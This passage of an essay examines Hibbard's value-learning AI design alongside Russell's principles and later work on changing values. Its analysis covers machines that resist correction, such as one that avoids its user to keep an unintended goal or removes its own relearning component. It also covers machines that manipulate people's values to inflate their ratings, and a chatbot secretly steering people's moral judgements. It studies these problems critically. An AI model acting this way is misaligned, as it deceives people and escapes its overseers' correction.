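Hibbard concedes that adding up different people's ratings has no rigorous basis. He offers the shared range, in which nobody can contribute less than 0 or more than 1, as a fair compromise, like the democratic principle of one person, one vote.

In practice, people who use more of the range have more influence. Suppose a village must either keep a wood or replace it with a railway. Ana, who avoids extreme numbers, rates the wood at 0.6 and the railway at 0.4. Ben rates the wood at 0.3 and the railway at 0.8. The railway wins on average, by 0.6 to 0.45. If Ana felt exactly the same but used the whole range, rating the wood at 1 and the railway at 0, the wood would win by 0.65 to 0.4. The redesign therefore has the same problem as life satisfaction surveys, that people use the scale differently. The kind of calibration that Benjamin and colleagues tried might reduce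 this problem, but only if it worked for individuals.

### What could be computed

Hibbard proved that a machine could find the best program in finite time, but his proof relies on trying every program up to a certain length. There are about 4 × 10^90 programs of up to 300 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a program that described humanity would be much longer. He suggests sampling possible futures instead of adding them all up, and dividing the model into separate parts.

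A language model could now roughly simulate Ines and rate futures described to it. But the second agent's search would find the model's mistakes, as it would with any imperfect judge. Even a perfect model of her would judge a future without living in it. Hibbard admits this weakness and says his design is intrusive. He thinks people might accept being modelled if the machine's purpose were public and their own values counted in its decisions.

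### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell proposed a similar approach in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His three principles are that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard compared the book with his own paper in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) and took the agreement as "a form of vindication". Russell suggested that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they preferred, while Hibbard favoured visualisations that people could explore. Hibbard also called his curve "a hack" and said there seemed to be no good theoretical answers about how to put human values into numbers.

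Hibbard's design differs from Russell's over uncertainty more than Hibbard allows. He says that his machine satisfies Russell's second principle because it knows nothing about people until it has learned a model. But it then keeps only the most probable program. Suppose a program in which Ines wants to leave her village has a probability of 51%, and one in which she wants to stay has a probability of 49%. Hibbard's second agent would act as if she certainly wanted to leave. Russell wants the machine to remain uncertain, which gives it a reason to ask her first.

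Both men oppose using machines to engineer people's preferences. Hibbard adds that it is an interesting question how people today would rate futures in which their values had changed.

### When people's values change

If the machine always used the ratings of 2012, it would eventually serve values that nobody held any more. Hibbard asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore wants the machine to relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step, and suggests that the people on the list could decide by consensus whom to add.

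If the machine relearns people's values, it can end up judging the future by values it has altered. Suppose it makes a series of small changes to Ines, and she rates each one slightly above being left alone. After each change the machine relearns her values, and the changed Ines judges the next one. After fifty changes she might welcome the operation that she would have rated at 0.2 at the start, even though the machine followed equation 10 every time.

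People may not notice such changes. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative, with a chatbot secretly told to shift their judgement. When it argued for leniency, the average immorality rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The study was small. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway, though the researchers report that this drift did not explain the result.

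A machine that predicts the relearning may also try to prevent it, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2002. In 2012 Hibbard proposed making relearning a fixed part of the machine, to be carried out whether or not it served the machine's current goals. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) admitted that the machine might then act to remove that part. He proposed to keep updating the values but give a score of 0 to any action that raises ratings by changing the people who give them. The machine would compare how people before and after an action rate the same events. The operation raises Ines's rating of the engineered life from 0.2 to 0.95, so it would score 0.

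This rule could also penalise good teaching. If Ines teaches a boy to love music, he may rate a musical life at 0.5 before the lessons and 0.8 afterwards. A machine that gave the same lessons would break the strictest version of Hibbard's rule, which allows no such increase at any later time. Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove the rule would prevent future corruption, but hoped to estimate the probability that it would.

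*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a more general form of the same repair, in which a machine judges possible futures by its current reward function. In one example, a machine is wrongly rewarded for collecting rocks, and its user will correct it to collect diamonds if it passes them. If the machine plans for the correction, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it chooses each action as though its goal would never change, it passes the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

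Hibbard's fixed relearning resembles the second machine, but the reassuring result assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world, and people's values do have such effects. If the machine made protesters docile, they would stop protesting, so it might have an incentive to do this even if their new ratings did not count.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that judging everything by a person's initial values can also make that person miserable. They adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. Unlike the struggling artist, who still believed in painting, Derek has changed his mind, but a machine that followed his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there.

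Derek's later self isn't automatically the better judge. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes learning new facts from a real change in values, which need not make a person's preferences more informed or rational. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would give some weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves. If only Ines's present and future ratings counted, the machine would operate on her when the future rating had more than two-thirds of the weight.

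Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how an assistant that follows a person's past values might slow their adaptation to a changing world. In the simplest version, the person lags by (α + λ)/(λ × w) steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it relearns the person's values, and w is how fast the person adapts. With the paper's usual settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. Relearning five times as fast cuts the lag to 24. This supports Hibbard's wish to relearn often, but the model assumes the world always has a best set of values for people to move towards, so it can't show whether a particular change is an improvement.

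Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found faults in all of them. The most cautious allows the machine to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would often prevent the machine from acting. They would instead limit how far it may change people's preferences and require that people endorse the outcome afterwards. The limits are essential because Ines, once altered, would endorse her operation.

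Another of the eight objectives uses the values people would have developed without the machine. This would stop the machine from choosing its own judges, while still allowing for people's values to change. But people's values can also change for the worse without the machine. If a man was going to fall for a conspiracy theory anyway, the machine would have to judge his future by the values he would have held as a conspiracy theorist.
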